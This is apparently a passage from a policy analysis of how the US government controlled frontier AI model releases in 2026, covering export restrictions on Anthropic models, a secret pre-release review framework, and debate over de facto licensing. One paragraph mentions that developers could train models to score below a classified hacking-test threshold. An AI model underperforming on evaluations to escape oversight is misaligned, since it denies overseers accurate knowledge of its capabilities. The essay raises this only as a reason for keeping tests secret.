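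The White House, by contrast, largely decides how its own executive orders apply. Companies cannot enforce Executive Order 12866 in court, and the order lets OIRA's administrator exempt further categories of rules. A president who wanted the example rule could therefore excuse Commerce from the full analysis even if the rule did not concern foreign affairs. Commerce would still need good reasons and evidence to survive a lawsuit, so it might save a year by skipping the analysis but lose in court as a result.

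Claiming the Administrative Procedure Act's exemption is riskier. Suppose skipping public comment saves six months, but losing in court voids the rule and sets Commerce back two years. Claiming the exemption then shortens the expected wait only if the chance of losing is below 20 percent. Commerce would do better to take comments, especially if its statute resembled the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors clearly expected a public process.

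Rules issued under export law are exempt from public comment and most lawsuits, so export law looks the most useful at first. It also applies inside the country, because Commerce treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, describes a far-reaching example. On June 12, 2026, Commerce required Anthropic to keep two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic turned them off for everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. Commerce lifted the restriction on June 30.

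For 18 days, Commerce effectively had the example rule's power to withhold a model, without a cost-benefit analysis or a public comment period. If the two models together provided $12 billion of surplus a year and users had no substitutes, the restriction would have cost about $600 million. It would then have broken even if it lowered the probability of a disaster with a million deaths by about 1 in 24,000. Users did have substitutes, so the real threshold was lower, and the restriction may well have met it. Officials did not have to publish any estimate, so nobody outside the government can tell whether it did.

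The other parts of the example rule fit export law less well. The act gives Commerce no general power to require audits or incident reports from a company that sells only to Americans, though officials could make tests a condition of an export license. Export rules also generally exclude technology that anyone can obtain, including published model weights. A developer facing a difficult licensing process might publish its weights to escape the controls, which would increase the danger.

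The exemption from the cost cap would help Commerce most, because the cap could otherwise block the rule. Preventing terrorists from using AI to kill a million people is a national security function in any ordinary sense. Commerce would still have to complete the analysis and take public comment, and courts could still review the rule. Commerce could also move the incident reports into a separate rule under the Defense Production Act, as it tried to do in 2024, although Congress has to renew most of that act periodically. Neither step would strengthen the evidence that the required safeguards work, which is the weakest part of the case.

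### Control without a rule

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, sets up a voluntary process for giving the government access to new models, not a rule. Under the order, officials develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare.

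A model's public release does not have to follow the 30 days. According to an article in Just Security, another national security law publication, the government and a developer could keep a model within a small group of partners indefinitely. The process also covers much less than the example rule. Its classified test measures hacking ability, so a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

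Officials finished the framework on time. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that they would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive branch is choosing, without legislation, which companies may release products and which customers get them.

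The government answered on October 30. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report by the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes the index of withheld records. The index lists a seven-page framework dated July 31 and 28 records, nearly all emails, in which officials told AI companies which partners were cleared to use a covered model early. Those records run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were clearing partners before the framework was complete and kept doing so afterward. The government cited a draft executive order, which it also withheld, as the legal basis. No text of the framework appears to have become public by early December.

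### Whether this is licensing

Although the order disclaims mandatory licensing, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare. He makes the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. On June 26, two weeks after Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In Conner's view, OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in name only because the company had seen what happened to Anthropic.

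The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right whose politics are quite different from his, agrees with him. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) also described the order as an involuntary approval system in practice. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* is more favorable. Kristian Stout, the center's director of innovation policy, praised the order for treating AI as a security issue without requiring a "federal permission slip" for every model. But he warned that the process could still favor established companies and give later administrations too much power over developers.

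Conner's two main examples are good evidence that the government can hold back a model when it wants to, but both happened before officials finished the framework, so they show little about how it works. Two cases also can't establish what would happen to a developer that refused. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, and another article in Just Security objects that a voluntary system can't bind an unwilling developer. The system may therefore be compulsory in practice for companies that depend on the government's goodwill, while a careless company, which needs it most, could stay out.

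Delays caused by informal requests can cost users as much as delays caused by a rule. OpenAI's customers waited at least 12 days for GPT-5.6. Using the example's figures, if every new model were delayed that long, users would lose about $20 billion a year, the same as under the licensing option in the comparison of alternatives. The government would need to do a full analysis before issuing a rule with that effect, but it can make a series of requests without one.

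The White House accord that six companies signed in September is a milder form of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to dates for carrying it out. They are to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to adopt minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have a board committee review their compliance. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A judge in a negligence case might therefore question a developer's lack of an auditor if its rivals had one.

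According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the president's Super Intelligence Force has also told developers to report incidents. The example rule would require the same thing, define which incidents must be reported, and set a penalty for failing to report them.

### What secrecy and speed cost

Informal control is much faster than issuing a rule. Officials needed 59 days to produce the framework, and Commerce restricted Anthropic's models three days after their release. OIRA review and public comment alone could take 240 days for the example rule, which is longer than some models remain the best available. If a new model could help someone attack a power grid next week, a president needs a way to act without first publishing a notice in the Federal Register.

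Some secrecy is reasonable. If a hacking test were published, attackers would learn what to look for and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. Companies are also more willing to show the government an unreleased model if their rivals won't see the results. These are much stronger reasons to hide the test questions and the model's details than to hide the rules of the process or its legal basis.

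Secrecy would hinder Commerce most in estimating how effective its own rule would be. The government's reviews of covered models could show how often testers find serious dangers and how often someone acts on the findings. If officials reviewed 20 models, found serious weaknesses in six and persuaded developers to fix four of them, they could publish those three numbers without naming a company. At present, however, Commerce could not put such figures in a public record, and commenters could not check them.

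Public evidence may be shrinking in other ways. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked Commerce's AI testing center to report informally to a White House office, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people think working closer to the president could bring it more influence and money, but private test results would not help Commerce defend a rule.

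The framework also makes the no-action baseline harder to describe. Suppose the framework already prevents a quarter of the failures that the example rule's measures would catch. The rule would then remove about 2.8 percent of the extinction risk instead of 3.8 percent, and its yearly benefit at the lower baseline probability would fall from $9 billion to about $6.8 billion. Some of the delays would happen even without the rule, which would lower its costs. Commerce would need to know how the framework works to make either adjustment, and it could not properly explain the adjustments in its public analysis while the framework's text remained secret.

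The legal basis is also weak, though developers would find it hard to challenge. A company that agrees to a request has no order to contest, and Executive Order 14409 creates no enforceable rights. Anthropic's other disputes with the government suggest that courts will sometimes intervene in national security cases, but not predictably. The Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Harris and Cho report that a California judge struck down one designation in August on constitutional and procedural grounds, and that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. Neither case concerned the release of a model.

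Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been justified. He wants Congress to grant that power openly, for limited periods, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Using such a power would be slower than a phone call from the White House but could still be much faster than issuing a rule, because officials would only have to apply a procedure Congress had already set.

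Arrangements that depend on a president's wishes also tend not to last. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, which removed the basis for the 2024 reporting proposal. Four months after issuing the AI Diffusion Rule, Commerce announced that it would not enforce it. To repeal a rule made through notice and comment, an agency normally has to propose the repeal, answer comments and give reasons that will hold up in court. These steps make it harder for a hostile administration to repeal a useful rule, but they also make it harder to repeal a rule that new evidence shows to be bad. A president who took office in January 2029 could revoke Executive Order 14409 on the first day, and developers that had relied on the government to test their models would then have to decide whether to pay for their own tests.
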